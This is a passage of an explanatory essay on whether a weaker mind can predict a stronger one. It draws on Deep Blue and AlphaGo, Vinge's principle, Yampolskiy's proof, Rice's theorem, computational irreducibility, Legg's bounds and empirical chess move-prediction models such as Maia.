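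Some readers thought the example was unfair. Yudkowsky assumed that the forecasts were calibrated, but he also wrote that the randomized player would sometimes open with a dreadful pawn move that Kasparov would never make. If the forecaster knows that Kasparov never plays that move, a calibrated forecast gives it almost no probability, so the randomized player will almost never play it either.

The readers were right about moves that even a weak player can recognize as bad, but other blunders are harder to rule out. Suppose 40 positions each offer a tempting queen sacrifice, which is sound in only four of them. The amateur can't tell which four, so he gives the sacrifice a 10% chance every time. Deep Blue plays it in exactly the four positions where it works, so the forecast is perfectly calibrated even though the amateur didn't know when Deep Blue would sacrifice its queen. RandomBlue also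 sacrifices its queen about four times, but at random, so on average 3.6 of those sacrifices are unsound.

Another reader objected that calibration is too fragile a standard. If a coin lands heads 99% of the time, a forecast of 50% for each side counts as calibrated, but a forecast of 49.9% heads and 50.1% tails counts as terrible. The criticism is fair, but the RandomBlue example doesn't depend on calibration. Even a badly calibrated amateur would make the same forecast for both opponents' next moves but have different expectations about who would win.

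### When a surprise is bad news

An unexpected move should lower the amateur's hopes of winning if Deep Blue plays it, and raise them if RandomBlue does. Arbital explains this by how each opponent chooses its moves. Deep Blue plays the move it rates highest. If it passes over the move the amateur expected, that move may have been worse than it looked, but the one it chose instead also beat every other option, so it is probably much better than the amateur thought.

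Suppose the amateur expects Deep Blue to make a safe move that would give it a 70% chance of winning. Deep Blue could instead sacrifice its queen. The amateur thinks there is a 95% chance that the sacrifice would be a mistake and cut Deep Blue's chance of winning to 40%, and a 5% chance that it would be brilliant and raise that chance to 95%. Deep Blue can distinguish the two cases and will sacrifice the queen only if doing so is brilliant. Before the move, the amateur should put Deep Blue's chance of winning at about 71%. If Deep Blue sacrifices the queen, the amateur should raise the estimate to 95%.

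Suppose a random draw picks this one move, with the same 5% probability for the sacrifice, and Deep Blue plays the rest of the game. The draw doesn't depend on whether the sacrifice is sound, so the sacrifice is still 95% likely to be a mistake. If the draw picks it, the estimate falls from about 69% to 43%. The surprisal of the sacrifice is 4.32 bits in both cases.

Even a weak opponent can make unpredictable moves that lead to a predictable result. Someone who picks legal moves at random will keep surprising the amateur and will almost certainly lose. When a more capable agent makes surprising moves, though, they are a reason to expect it to do better.

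How much the amateur should revise the forecast after a surprising move depends on what else the opponent could have played and how well the amateur understands the position. A strange sacrifice suggests a trap if the opponent had several good alternatives, but an opponent who is already losing may just be gambling. If the move lets the amateur give checkmate at once, it was probably a blunder, however strong the opponent. The amateur is much less likely to be wrong about an immediate checkmate than about the long-term value of a sacrifice.

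Chess players admire moves that a weaker player would underrate. Zaidi and Guerzhoy (2024), in *Predicting User Perception of Move Brilliance in Chess*, trained a neural network to recognize moves that Lichess users had marked as brilliant. For each move, the network received evaluations from a strong chess engine and from Maia, a weaker engine that imitates human players. It classified 79% of moves correctly, where guessing would get 50%. When the researchers replaced Maia's estimate of the winning chances after a move with the lowest possible value, the network's brilliance score rose by an average of 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1. The effect is small, and it concerns which moves people praise, so it doesn't show how often a strong player's surprising moves are good.

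Observers can also mistake a random move for a sign of skill. Near the end of the first game of Kasparov's 1997 match against Deep Blue, the computer made a puzzling move, reportedly because a bug left it unable to choose and triggered a fail-safe. Andy Boyd of the University of Houston recounts the writer Nate Silver's argument that Kasparov took the move as evidence of superior intelligence and lost confidence. Kasparov won that game but lost the match, though Boyd adds that nobody will ever fully know how the move affected him. If Silver is right, Kasparov saw skill in a move that was closer to one of RandomBlue's.

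Experts had similar trouble in 2016 with AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, when it beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one. The most famous surprise was its 37th move in the second game, which it went on to win. Fan Hui, a professional whom AlphaGo had beaten earlier, says on Google Arts & Culture that AlphaGo calculated a one in ten thousand chance that a human player would choose that move. Anyone who had used that figure to forecast AlphaGo's move would have had a surprisal of 13.3 bits.

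Not all of AlphaGo's surprising moves were good. Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), a log of the match, lists a mistake at move 79 of the fourth game, which AlphaGo lost. In the fifth game, a commentator thought move 48 looked like a similar mistake, but AlphaGo won, and the log suggests the move might have been creative. The win doesn't show that the move was good, because a strong player can make a mistake and still win.

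### Agents understood only by their goals

Dennett's method attributes both beliefs and desires to an agent. If the agent is much more capable than the predictor, the desires may be all the predictor can use. The AI researcher Abram Demski gives the example of Bob, who thinks Alice knows everything he knows and perhaps more. Bob expects her plans to be at least as good as any he could devise, so he can't work out what she will do. He can only expect outcomes that would serve her goals. Demski calls this Vingean agency.

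Bob doesn't think Alice is mistaken about anything, so his best guess at what she believes is whatever he believes, and he has little reason to keep track of her beliefs separately. If he knows that she wants cheese and sees her turn left, he can conclude that there is probably cheese on the left.

Vanessa Kosoy, another AI researcher, replied that Bob may have seen evidence that Alice hasn't. However intelligent Alice is, she can't infer some facts without any information about the world. In poker, an amateur holding a very strong hand can predict that a champion may misjudge it, because the champion can't see the cards. Bob can ignore Alice's beliefs only if she has more skill than he does and at least as much information.

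Vingean agency disappears if Bob becomes smarter than Alice. Once he can work out each of her steps, he learns nothing more about what she will do from knowing her goal. This is a puzzle because whether Alice is an agent seems to be a fact about Alice, not about Bob. Demski thinks it also reveals a gap in the standard mathematical theory of rational choice. Theorists using it infer an agent's probabilities and preferences from a complete set of its decisions, including how it would decide in situations it will never face, so they have no Vingean uncertainty left to study.

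One reader saw no puzzle, arguing that helium's low density is a good explanation of why a balloon rises even if someone with enough computing power could instead calculate the motion of every molecule. Demski replied that the theory of agency may be like the physics of entropy, which makes little sense without reference to an observer's uncertainty.

Kosoy connected Demski's idea to the amount of computing required. On her account, the same system can look like an agent to an observer with little computing power but not to one with plenty. For example, a reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* pointed out that someone with enough time could work through Deep Blue's program on paper. That person would not need to think about Deep Blue's goals.

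This mostly resolves the puzzle. An observer who gains enough computing power no longer needs to know the agent's goal to make a forecast. But a forecast based on the goal is still correct and takes less work, as in Dennett's contest between the human and the Martian. Demski notes that someone who understands exactly how ants find the food in a kitchen can save effort by assuming they will find it.

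*Relative Abstracted Agency*, an essay by Audere that draws on Kosoy's work, proposes a way to measure this. The measure is the value to an observer of learning one bit of information about a system's goals, divided by the value of learning one bit about its physical state. This ratio should be above 1 for an artificial superintelligence and below 1 for a rock, whose position is more useful to know than any goal one might attribute to it. A reader asked how to separate the two kinds of information, which is difficult because a machine's goals are part of its physical state.

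The essay also describes how a predictor's method should depend on how capable the predictor is compared with the agent. An amateur forecasting a game against the world's best player can rely on the player's goal alone. A competent player with some chance of winning can ask what they would do in the opponent's place. Someone who knows the opponent's weaknesses can use those too, as Kasparov did when he steered Deep Blue towards positions that required long-term planning. An observer with enough information and computing power can simulate the agent completely.

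### Where the pattern holds

The standard example of Vingean uncertainty is an amateur playing chess against Deep Blue. As Deep Blue improves, the amateur becomes surer of the result and less sure of Deep Blue's next move. This requires a known goal, because if someone had secretly paid Deep Blue's operators to lose, the amateur would predict the wrong result. It also requires a rich domain and a real gap in skill.

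*Rich domain*, a short reference entry, defines richness relative to the predictor's intelligence and sets two conditions. First, the domain has too many possible strategies, with too little order among them, for the predictor to find all the best ones. Second, its known rules don't let the predictor easily rule out particular events or achievements. Chess meets the first condition for any human, but it meets the second only if play can leave the board. *Logical game* describes a universe that contains only the board and two players, in which nobody can break the rules, and concludes that chess there is not rich. In the real world, as *Real is rich* points out, a player can also bribe the opponent or swap the pieces when nobody is looking. An amateur who considers only legal moves could then miss the winning action.

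The first condition is the important one for predicting moves on the board, and tic-tac-toe fails it. An adult can learn the best reply to every position and then draw against any opponent, however intelligent. When the adult threatens to complete a row, a perfect opponent will block, so that move has zero surprisal. Some uncertainty remains where several moves are equally good. All nine opening moves lead to a draw with perfect play, so a forecast that gives each the same probability has an entropy of 3.17 bits. But a more capable opponent would not increase this uncertainty, and no opening move would change the expected result. A randomized player built from the adult's forecasts would also draw every game, because the adult would give losing moves zero probability.

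The agent's moves are hard to predict because it is more capable than the predictor, but its victory is predictable because it is more capable than its opponent. When an amateur plays Deep Blue, these two skill gaps are the same, because the amateur is both the predictor and the opponent. But an amateur who watches two much stronger, evenly matched players can't predict their moves or who will win.

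Deep Blue and Kasparov were close to equal over their two matches. In 12 games, Kasparov won four, Deep Blue won three and five were drawn. A spectator who knew those proportions in advance, but not the order of the results, would still have faced an entropy of 1.55 bits per game, barely less than the 1.58 bits for three equally likely results. A stronger Deep Blue would have made the result easier to predict only once it was clearly better than Kasparov.

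## Can a weaker mind predict a stronger one?

One amateur's failure to guess Deep Blue's moves doesn't show that every weaker player would fail. Vinge's principle is the general claim that an agent can't predict exactly what a smarter agent will do. Arbital's version applies only to domains too complicated for perfect play, and to predictors working "without machine aid". In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) omits both restrictions and offers a proof that nobody can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence, which he defines as a system smarter than any person.

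### The argument from copying

Yampolskiy assumes that such predictions are possible and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can predict every decision a superintelligence makes.
2. Anyone who can predict all of an agent's decisions can make the same decisions.
3. Anyone who can make the same decisions as an agent is as smart as that agent.
4. A superintelligence is, by definition, smarter than any person.
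5. The person in step 1 therefore can't exist.

Arbital makes the same argument about chess. If you knew where Deep Blue would move, you could play at least as well by making that move yourself. Yampolskiy argues that even people who knew a smarter system's final goals could not predict its actions both exactly and reliably, though he grants that they may still do better than chance.

Step 2 works only if the predictor can forecast what the agent would do in the predictor's own situation. Someone who could predict Deep Blue's moves only in its games against Kasparov would not know what it would play in their own games. The predictor must also be able to carry out the decisions they predict. Any chess player can play the moves Deep Blue would choose, but an investor who predicts every trade a large fund will make might not have the money to copy them.

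A predictor that can copy better decisions also may not do so. A reader commenting on *more on predicting agents*, an essay about prediction as a measure of intelligence, imagines that Alice favors teamwork and Bob favors independence. Each can predict what the other will do, but each believes their own way is better and sticks to it. If teamwork works better, Bob gets worse results than Alice even though he predicts her perfectly. This is an exception to the argument if capability means how well an agent achieves results. The argument must therefore also assume that the predictor knows the agent's decisions are better, as the amateur facing Deep Blue does.

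"Smarter" in step 4 also has to refer to a particular domain. A pocket calculator can predict a mathematician's answer to any long multiplication, as long as the mathematician makes no slips. The calculator is far less capable in almost every other way, but it is at least as good at multiplication. A predictor that is much weaker than an agent overall can therefore still predict all the agent's decisions in one domain.

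A stronger mind can also fail to predict a weaker one. In a passage Yampolskiy quotes, Arbital notes that an AI could be less competent than people overall and still surprise them, if it searches among strategies that people have difficulty handling.

### Running a copy, or working it out on paper

A beginner can predict every move of a deterministic engine by running a copy of it on a laptop. This doesn't refute the argument that a weaker player can't predict a stronger one, because the beginner could use the same laptop to play equally well. Without the laptop, the beginner is weaker and can't predict the moves.

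The same issue arises when a person runs the engine's program by hand, though this is much slower. Suppose an engine examines 100 million positions per second and a person with its program, pencil and paper can work through one per second. The person would need more than three years to reproduce one second of the engine's work. The Arbital reader who suggested working through Deep Blue's program on paper argued that people are therefore as competent as Deep Blue, only slower, and that Vinge's principle holds only under a time limit.

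Someone who is allowed centuries to predict one of Deep Blue's moves must also be allowed centuries to choose a move. With that much time, the person could play exactly as Deep Blue does and would not be the weaker player. This seems like a case of a weaker player predicting a stronger one only because the person gets unlimited time to predict, while their chess is judged by what they can do in three minutes.

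Arbital's *Vinge's Law*, an entry on the rule that characters can't be much smarter than their authors, cites the writer Larry Niven's observation that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. Authors therefore find it easier to depict a mind that thinks faster than their own than one that thinks better.

A theorem in computer science limits how quickly a predictor can work. *Free agency and determinism* (2021) quotes the physicist Seth Lloyd's version, which treats agents as programs that answer yes or no. Any general method for finding out what such a program will decide within a given time must, for some decisions, take longer than that time, even if the program is deterministic. But the predictor may not need much more time than the agent. *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), an essay by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, notes that predicting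 another person's choices takes only "a bit more computational power" than that person has.

### How often the predictor must be wrong

Yampolskiy's proof reaches a contradiction only if the predictor is never wrong, so it doesn't rule out predicting some of a stronger agent's decisions. A weak player can foresee a stronger player's forced moves, and someone who may choose which decisions to forecast can skip the hard ones. Fiction writers similarly give their brilliant characters only puzzles that those characters can solve.

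The copying argument does set a minimum error rate for the predictor. Suppose an agent solves 90% of a set of problems that each have one right answer, while the predictor can solve at most 60% by any method available to it. One of those methods is to predict the agent's answer and give the same one. If the predictor mispredicts the agent's answer on a share ε of the problems, copying solves at least 90% − ε of them. This can't be more than 60%, so ε must be at least 30%. The predictor might still predict up to 70% of the agent's answers correctly.

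More generally, let *g* be the average gap in results per decision between the agent and the best the predictor can do. Let *L* be the most that one wrongly copied decision can cost. The share of wrong predictions is then at least

$$\varepsilon \ge \frac{g}{L}$$

This minimum can be very low. Suppose a stronger player's moves are better by an average of one percentage point of winning chances, while a single blunder can lose all 100 points. The formula then gives a minimum of only one wrong prediction in 100 moves. An amateur will make many more than that because chess is hard for amateurs, not because of the copying argument.

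Yampolskiy suggests estimating a predictor's surprise as proportional to the difference in intelligence between the predictor and the agent. The minimum share of errors grows with that difference, but actual surprise doesn't have to. The amateur would find it harder to predict a player who chose moves by rolling dice than to predict many good players. *more on predicting agents* considers ranking agents by which can predict the other, but the reader who imagined Alice and Bob points out in the same comment that, by that ranking, nothing would be smarter than a true random number generator.

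A predictor that is less capable than an agent in some domain can't foresee all of the agent's better decisions there, provided it could recognize and carry out those decisions. Its capability depends on the skill, information, computing time and tools it can use before the decision is due. The same limit applies to an agent that designs a more capable successor. The limit is on exact, general prediction, so the predictor may still forecast many actions correctly. It doesn't apply to forecasts of results.

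### Rice's theorem

Yampolskiy also cites two ideas from the theory of computation as related limits on prediction. One is Rice's theorem, published in 1953, which concerns a program's behavior, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs, rather than how its code is written. The theorem shows that if some programs have a certain behavioral property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

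*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof, which relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program ever outputs "yes". To find out whether a program M stops on an input *w*, someone could write a new program that runs M on *w* and outputs "yes" if M stops. The new program outputs "yes" exactly when M stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Since that is impossible, the checker can't exist.

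The proof doesn't depend on the programs being capable of anything impressive. A program of a few lines that does nothing but arithmetic can try positive whole numbers *a*, *b* and *c* and exponents *n* above 2, one combination after another, and answer "yes" if it finds that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*. For more than 350 years, nobody knew whether such a program would ever answer. Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in the 1990s showed that it never will.

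The example also shows that people can sometimes predict a particular program even though no method works for all of them. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) makes the same point about the halting problem: an algorithm may answer correctly for some inputs, but it must fail on infinitely many others. Despite Rice's theorem, anyone with a copy of a chess engine that has to move within three minutes can learn its move in a given position by running it for three minutes.

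Researchers disagree about how much Rice's theorem implies for AI. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, use it to argue that no method can determine whether an arbitrary AI model meets a given standard of alignment. They add that developers could still build models from operations already proved to meet the standard, and recommend designs that always stop after a finite number of steps. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that the theorem can't in general settle whether people can check an arbitrary machine for traits such as being moral or contained.

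Recent papers also try to connect undecidability with agency. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) states a theorem that for any autonomous agent, there is at least one property for which no procedure can always predict whether the agent and its environment will ever reach a state with that property. Even so, it may still be possible to predict the agent's next action, or whether it will win a game. *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem* (2025) starts from an AI system that is computationally universal, meaning that it could run any program given enough time and memory, and concludes that no finite hierarchy of control can guarantee full predictability. But some extremely simple systems are also universal, so universality is a poor measure of capability.

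### Computational irreducibility

One of those simple systems comes from Stephen Wolfram's work on rows of cells that each contain a 0 or a 1. At every step, each cell takes a new value that depends only on its own value and those of its two neighbors. Three cells can have eight combinations of values, and a rule assigns a 0 or a 1 to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

For some rules, we can easily predict a later state without working through the steps before it. Under rule 128, a cell is 1 at the next step only if it and both its neighbors are 1 now. A solid block of 1s therefore loses one cell at each end per step, so a block of 1,001 cells shrinks to a single cell after 500 steps.

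Under rule 110, a cell becomes 0 if the values of its left neighbor, itself and its right neighbor are 111, 100 or 000, and 1 otherwise. This rule is computationally universal. It is also computationally irreducible, Wolfram's term for a process with no shortcut, so finding its state after a million steps takes a million steps of work. Wolfram conjectured that most systems have no such shortcut. Yampolskiy describes this as the principle that nobody can predict a program's complex behavior without running it.

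Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, show that the usual definition of computational irreducibility is too restrictive. It requires that a state can be reached only by going through exactly the same earlier states, so an algorithm that passed through slightly different states and corrected the result at the end would count as a shortcut, even if it saved no work. Their broader definition does not count such near copies as shortcuts. They prove that if a system is irreducible in this sense, no computation can find its later states faster than simulating it.

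Rule 110 has no goals or skills, so irreducibility can't be a sign of capability. A highly capable player can also be easy to predict. Programmers have calculated perfect play for chess positions with few pieces left and stored the results in databases. A program that uses such a database never makes a mistake in those positions, and anyone with the same database can look up a move it will play.

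Irreducibility also doesn't prevent a predictor from getting the answer first. Zwirn and Delahaye note that a faster computer running the same program will finish earlier. They add that the concept makes sense only for an endless series of questions, such as the state after every possible number of steps. For any single answer, the fastest program is one that just prints it. So irreducibility can't show that a particular chess move is unpredictable.

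### How complex a general predictor must be

A different limit applies to predictors that have to cope with many kinds of behavior. Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, considers predictors that see the beginning of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. A predictor learns a sequence if, after some point, it never makes another mistake. The complexity of a sequence or predictor, written *K*, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. Legg proves that if a predictor *p* can learn every computable sequence with complexity up to *n*, then

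$$K(p) > n - c$$

where *c* is a constant that doesn't depend on *n* or *p*. The predictor must therefore be about as complex as the most complex sequences it is sure to learn. This is true even if it has unlimited time, memory and data.

The proof builds an infinite binary sequence one digit at a time. At each step, *p* predicts the next digit from the digits so far, and the opposite digit is added to the sequence. The predictor is wrong every time, so it never learns this sequence, which must therefore have complexity above *n*. But a program for producing the sequence needs only a copy of *p* and a short instruction to reverse its predictions. The sequence's complexity is thus at most *K*(*p*) plus a constant, so *K*(*p*) must be above *n* minus that constant.

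Letting the predictor give probabilities doesn't help. The program can choose whichever digit the predictor considers less likely, and the predictor then does no better than tossing a coin. Legg also shows that the limit is nearly exact, because some predictors that learn every sequence up to complexity *n* are only slightly more complex than *n*.

Complexity here means program length, not capability, so this result only resembles a mathematical version of Vinge's principle. A program can be long because it contains a million random digits that make it no better at anything. Given enough time, a short program can play perfect chess using only the rules and an instruction to search every possible continuation. The sequence in the proof is hard to predict because the program that generates it runs the predictor and then outputs something different from the prediction. An agent with no reason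 to defeat its predictor would not do this.

The limit also applies only to learning every sequence up to some complexity, so a simple predictor can still learn particular sequences that are much more complex. Legg's example is a predictor that always guesses 0. It learns any sequence that starts with a long string of random digits and then has 0s forever, however complex the random part is.

Speed also matters. Legg shows that a single, fairly simple predictor can learn every sequence whose first *n* digits some program can write in fewer than 2ⁿ steps, once *n* is large enough. After seeing *n* digits, the predictor runs every program up to *n* bits long for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each. It then predicts the next digit using the first program on its list whose output matches what it has seen. Sequences that require complex predictors therefore take too many steps for any real machine to produce for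 long.

But the simple predictor is far too slow to use. After 100 digits, it would have to run about 2¹⁰¹ programs for 2¹⁰¹ steps each, or about 6 × 10⁶⁰ steps. If the measure of complexity includes computing time, Legg's limit applies again, because a program that reverses a fast predictor's answers is nearly as fast as the predictor. So the result, like the copying argument, depends on what resources each side has.

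### Forecasts that leave out the details

Even an irreducible process can be predictable if the predictor ignores some details. Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004), in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, tested this on Wolfram's 256 rules. They divided the row of cells into blocks and replaced each block with a single symbol, deliberately losing information. They then looked for a new rule that could predict how the symbols would change. A new rule passed if running the original system and then summarizing it gave the same result as summarizing first and then running the new rule.

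Israeli and Goldenfeld found such a summary for 240 of the 256 rules. For example, rule 146 produces patterns that look random. They grouped its cells into threes and recorded a 1 if all three cells were 1 and a 0 otherwise. Every three steps of rule 146 then corresponded to one step of rule 128, under which solid blocks of 1s shrink at a steady rate. A predictor can therefore tell when a large block of 1s will disappear, even if it can't predict most individual cells.

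The evidence that truly irreducible systems have useful, predictable summaries is weaker. Nobody had proved that rule 146 was irreducible, and rule 110 was the only one of the 256 rules for which Israeli and Goldenfeld knew of a proof. The only easily predictable summary of rule 110 was trivial, since it relied on the fact that the pattern 01010 can appear at the start but never afterwards. To show that better summaries are possible, they described a system in which each cell holds both a letter that follows rule 110 and a digit that follows rule 128. The digits are easy to predict even though the whole system is irreducible. But the letters and digits don't affect each other, while an agent's actions do affect its results.

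In 1998, several writers made a similar case against Vinge's claim that the world after superhuman intelligence would be unknowable. Yampolskiy quotes two of them, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who expected a superintelligence to colonize space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. If there were several competing agents, Bostrom thought economics could be used to predict some of their behavior. He also suggested listing the values that the creators of the first superintelligence might plausibly have, and predicting for each set that the superintelligence would gradually arrange matter into whatever structures served those values best.

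Bostrom's last forecast assumes that the creators succeed in passing on their values, and it may also be very vague. Bostrom admitted that even someone who knew that a superintelligence's goal was to maximize pleasure might not be able to work out what the universe would then look like. The forecaster would know the goal but not the best way to achieve it, just as the amateur knows that Deep Blue is trying to reach checkmate. A specific enough prediction about results can therefore involve the same logical uncertainty as a prediction about moves.

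The physicist Michael Nielsen argued that a future is predictable to some extent if people have reason to consider some possibilities more likely than others. They could start by ruling out what the laws of physics forbid, such as sending signals faster than light. They can also discover new limits by working out the consequences of known laws. In 1982, physicists used only facts about quantum mechanics known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state, a limit that applies to any agent, however intelligent.

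Such forecasts are only as reliable as the laws behind them. Fox is confident that no machine will ever break the laws of physics, or compute a function that an idealized computer with unlimited time and memory could not. But he warns that experts have often been wrong when they declared that machines would never do something, such as beat a top professional at Go.

In a reply to his critics, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against the economist Robin Hanson's view that a mind with human-level cognition could understand more advanced minds at least in general terms. Vinge had once suggested that superhuman minds might achieve any goal that people could state and objectively measure, but he accepted that Nielsen had given good examples of goals that nobody could achieve. He still leaned intuitively toward the stronger claim that superhuman minds would be unknowable. He considered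 the milder claim, that progress in their world would be less knowable than progress in the past, "still very credible."

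## What chess shows about skill and predictability

The copying argument is consistent with a weaker predictor guessing most of a stronger agent's actions, so only measurement can show how many it guesses. Chess is well suited to measuring this because players have numerical skill ratings and websites hold records of more than a billion games.

### Ratings and accuracy

The Elo system, named after the physicist Arpad Elo, gives each player a number and forecasts a game from the difference between the two players' numbers. If a player's rating is *d* points above the opponent's, the player's expected score, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

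$$E=\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

A 200-point rating lead gives an expected score of 0.76, and a 400-point lead gives 0.91. After a game, each player's rating rises or falls according to how far the result differed from the expected score. Masters typically have ratings of at least 2200, grandmasters above 2500 and recent world champions around 2800. The expected score depends only on the difference between two ratings, so ratings from separate groups of players, such as Lichess users and tournament players, aren't directly comparable.

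A forecast of who will win a chess game depends on the gap in skill between the players, not on how good they both are. Johnson (2026), in *ChessMimic*, took one position from each of 4.8 million fast Lichess games, in which large rating gaps are rare. When a position where the player to move went on to win was compared with one where the player to move went on to lose, a forecast based on ratings alone gave the eventual winner the better chance 55.5% of the time. A neural network that also received the board and both clocks did so 77.7% of the time. The network's average error was almost the same for beginners as for players rated above 2200, so skill by itself did little to make results more predictable.

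For single moves, the usual measure is move-matching accuracy, the share of positions in which the predictor's first choice is the move the player made. With 20 legal moves, a random guess would be right 5% of the time. Accuracy is cruder than surprisal because a miss counts the same whether the predictor gave the played move a 30% chance or a 0.1% chance.

### Agreement with a strong engine

A predictor who follows Dennett's method expects the player to find the best move. Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, measured how often players chose the move that a strong engine, Rybka 3, ranked first. They collected tournament games in which both players were rated near the same round number, from 1600 to 2700. They left out the first eight moves of each game and positions where one side was more than three pawns ahead. They estimated the engine's rating at the search depth they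 used to be about 2650 to 2700.

Stronger chess players were easier to predict when the prediction was always the engine's top-ranked move. In games from 2006 to 2009, players rated 1600 chose that move 42.9% of the time, compared with 46.1% at 2000, 51.8% at 2400 and 56.3% at 2700.

Regan and Haworth also built a model that gives a probability to every legal move. Let δᵢ be how much worse move *i* is than the best move, in pawns, with differences scaled down when one side is already well ahead. The model first calculates a weight for each move:

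$$y_i=e^{-(\delta_i/s)^c}$$

It then finds the probabilities that add up to 1 and satisfy

$$p_i=p_0^{\,1/y_i}$$

where *p*₀ is the probability of the best move. The parameter *s*, sensitivity, sets how small a difference the player can notice, with lower values for finer judgment. The parameter *c*, consistency, reflects how reliably the player avoids inferior moves. From 1600 to 2700, the fitted value of *s* fell from 0.168 to 0.080, while *c* rose from 0.436 to 0.513.

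Suppose a position has only two legal moves, and one is half a pawn worse after scaling. With these values, the model predicts that a 1600 player will choose the better move 75% of the time and a 2700 player 86% of the time. If the two moves are equally good, each has a probability of 50% whatever the player's rating. Skill therefore makes a move easier to predict only if the options differ in quality.

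Near-ties between moves help explain why agreement rose so slowly. Between ratings of 1600 and 2700, the average loss per move fell by 59% by the engine's evaluation, but the share of moves on which player and engine disagreed fell only from 57% to 44%. The average disagreement lost the player about 0.13 scaled pawns at 2700, compared with 0.24 at 1600. Some of the disagreements at 2700 may also have been the engine's mistakes, since it was no stronger than those players.

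### Predictors that learn from human games

A predictor can instead learn what people of a given strength usually play. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, compared this approach with the engines Stockfish, which searches ahead to a set depth, and Leela, a neural network that learned by playing against itself. Their own system, Maia, uses a network like Leela's but learned from human games. It has a separate version for each of nine Lichess rating bands from 1100 to 1900, each trained on 12 million games. They tested the systems on about 500,000 positions per band, excluding openings and moves made with under 30 seconds on the clock.

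Stockfish matched between 33% and 41% of human moves, depending on its search depth and the players' ratings. Every version predicted stronger players more accurately. At a depth of 15 half-moves, it matched 41.1% of moves by players rated 1900 and about 36% of moves by players rated 1100. A strong Stockfish predicted weak players better than most weaker versions did, so weakening the engine did not make it err as people do.

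How often Leela matched human players' moves depended on how long it had trained. An early version was most accurate for the weakest players, at 26.3%, and the strongest version was most accurate for players rated 1900, at 46.0%. A version in between matched about 40% of moves at every skill level.

Maia predicted human moves more accurately than both engines throughout this range, and each version did best near the ratings of the players it had learned from. The 1100 version peaked at 50.8%, the 1500 version at 52.2% and the 1900 version at 52.9%. At 1900, Maia, which learned from human play, was about 12 percentage points more accurate than Stockfish, which looks for the best move.

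Later models predicted human moves more accurately. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a model trained on sequences of moves, much as language models are trained on text. Allie matched 55.7% of human moves in a new test set, against 51.6% for Maia. Maia-3, described in *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026), matched 57.1% on the same set. The smallest Maia-3 model had an average surprisal of 2.0 bits per move, equal to that of an even choice among four moves.

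Johnson compared several of these systems by rating on the April 2026 games. ChessMimic, Johnson's own system, has a separate small model for each rating band.

| Player's Lichess rating | Maia-2 | ChessMimic | Maia-3 (largest) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1000 | 47.8% | 51.1% | 51.4% |
| 1200–1300 | 51.4% | 54.6% | 54.9% |
| 1500–1600 | 52.7% | 55.9% | 56.5% |
| 1800–1900 | 53.9% | 57.7% | 58.5% |
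| 2000–2100 | 54.2% | 58.6% | 59.9% |
| 2200 and above | 53.7% | 59.8% | 61.9% |

Maia-2, from 2024, predicted the top group of players slightly less accurately than the group below, but the two newer systems were more accurate with each higher rating band. Even so, Monroe and colleagues report that Maia-3's accuracy appears to fall for players rated above about 2600. They leave open whether these players are inherently less predictable or the model isn't yet good enough to predict their moves.

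### Errors, ties and missing information

Monroe and colleagues see weak players' moves as simple but inconsistent, and strong players' moves as consistent but sophisticated. In the surprisal formula, weak players have a high H(q), while D(q‖p), the loss from the predictor's own errors, can be larger for strong players.

The effect of model size supports this. In Johnson's comparison, the largest Maia-3 model was more accurate than the smallest by 0.9 points for players rated below 1000 and by 2.7 points for those above 2200. Search likewise improved Allie's predictions only for players rated 2300 or higher, and in the earlier study it cut Maia's accuracy by five to ten points.

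Some moves by weak players look random only because the model lacks information about the player. A move that seems random for 1200-rated players in general may be one player's habit. When Monroe and colleagues gave a small model the seven previous positions as well as the current one, its accuracy rose from 54.0% to 55.4%, with most of the gain at low ratings. They suggest that earlier moves reveal something about the player. *Matilda* (2026), a paper on modeling individual players, reports that adapting Maia to one person's past games raises accuracy by four to five percentage points, but only with at least 5,000 games.

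How predictable a move is also depends on how many good moves are available, separately from the player's skill. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg found that Maia and Leela both predicted moves more accurately as the gap between the best and second-best moves widened, which fits Dennett's point about forced moves. Predictions are also much more accurate when several guesses are allowed. ChessMimic's first choice was right 56.2% of the time, but the move played was among its top five 91.3% of the time.

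People can also play worse while becoming easier to predict. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) trained a model that takes account of the players' clocks. When players had less than 5% of their time left, their moves weakened their positions more than twice as much on average as when they had over half. The model correctly predicted 59.1% of these hurried moves and 54.8% of the unhurried ones. Players tend to run short of time late in a game, and Zhang and colleagues found that moves become easier to predict near the end, so the positions may account for much of the difference.

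The same problem affects the comparisons by rating, because strong and weak players reach different positions. None of these studies gave players of every level the same positions, so they don't show that skill alone explains the rise in accuracy.

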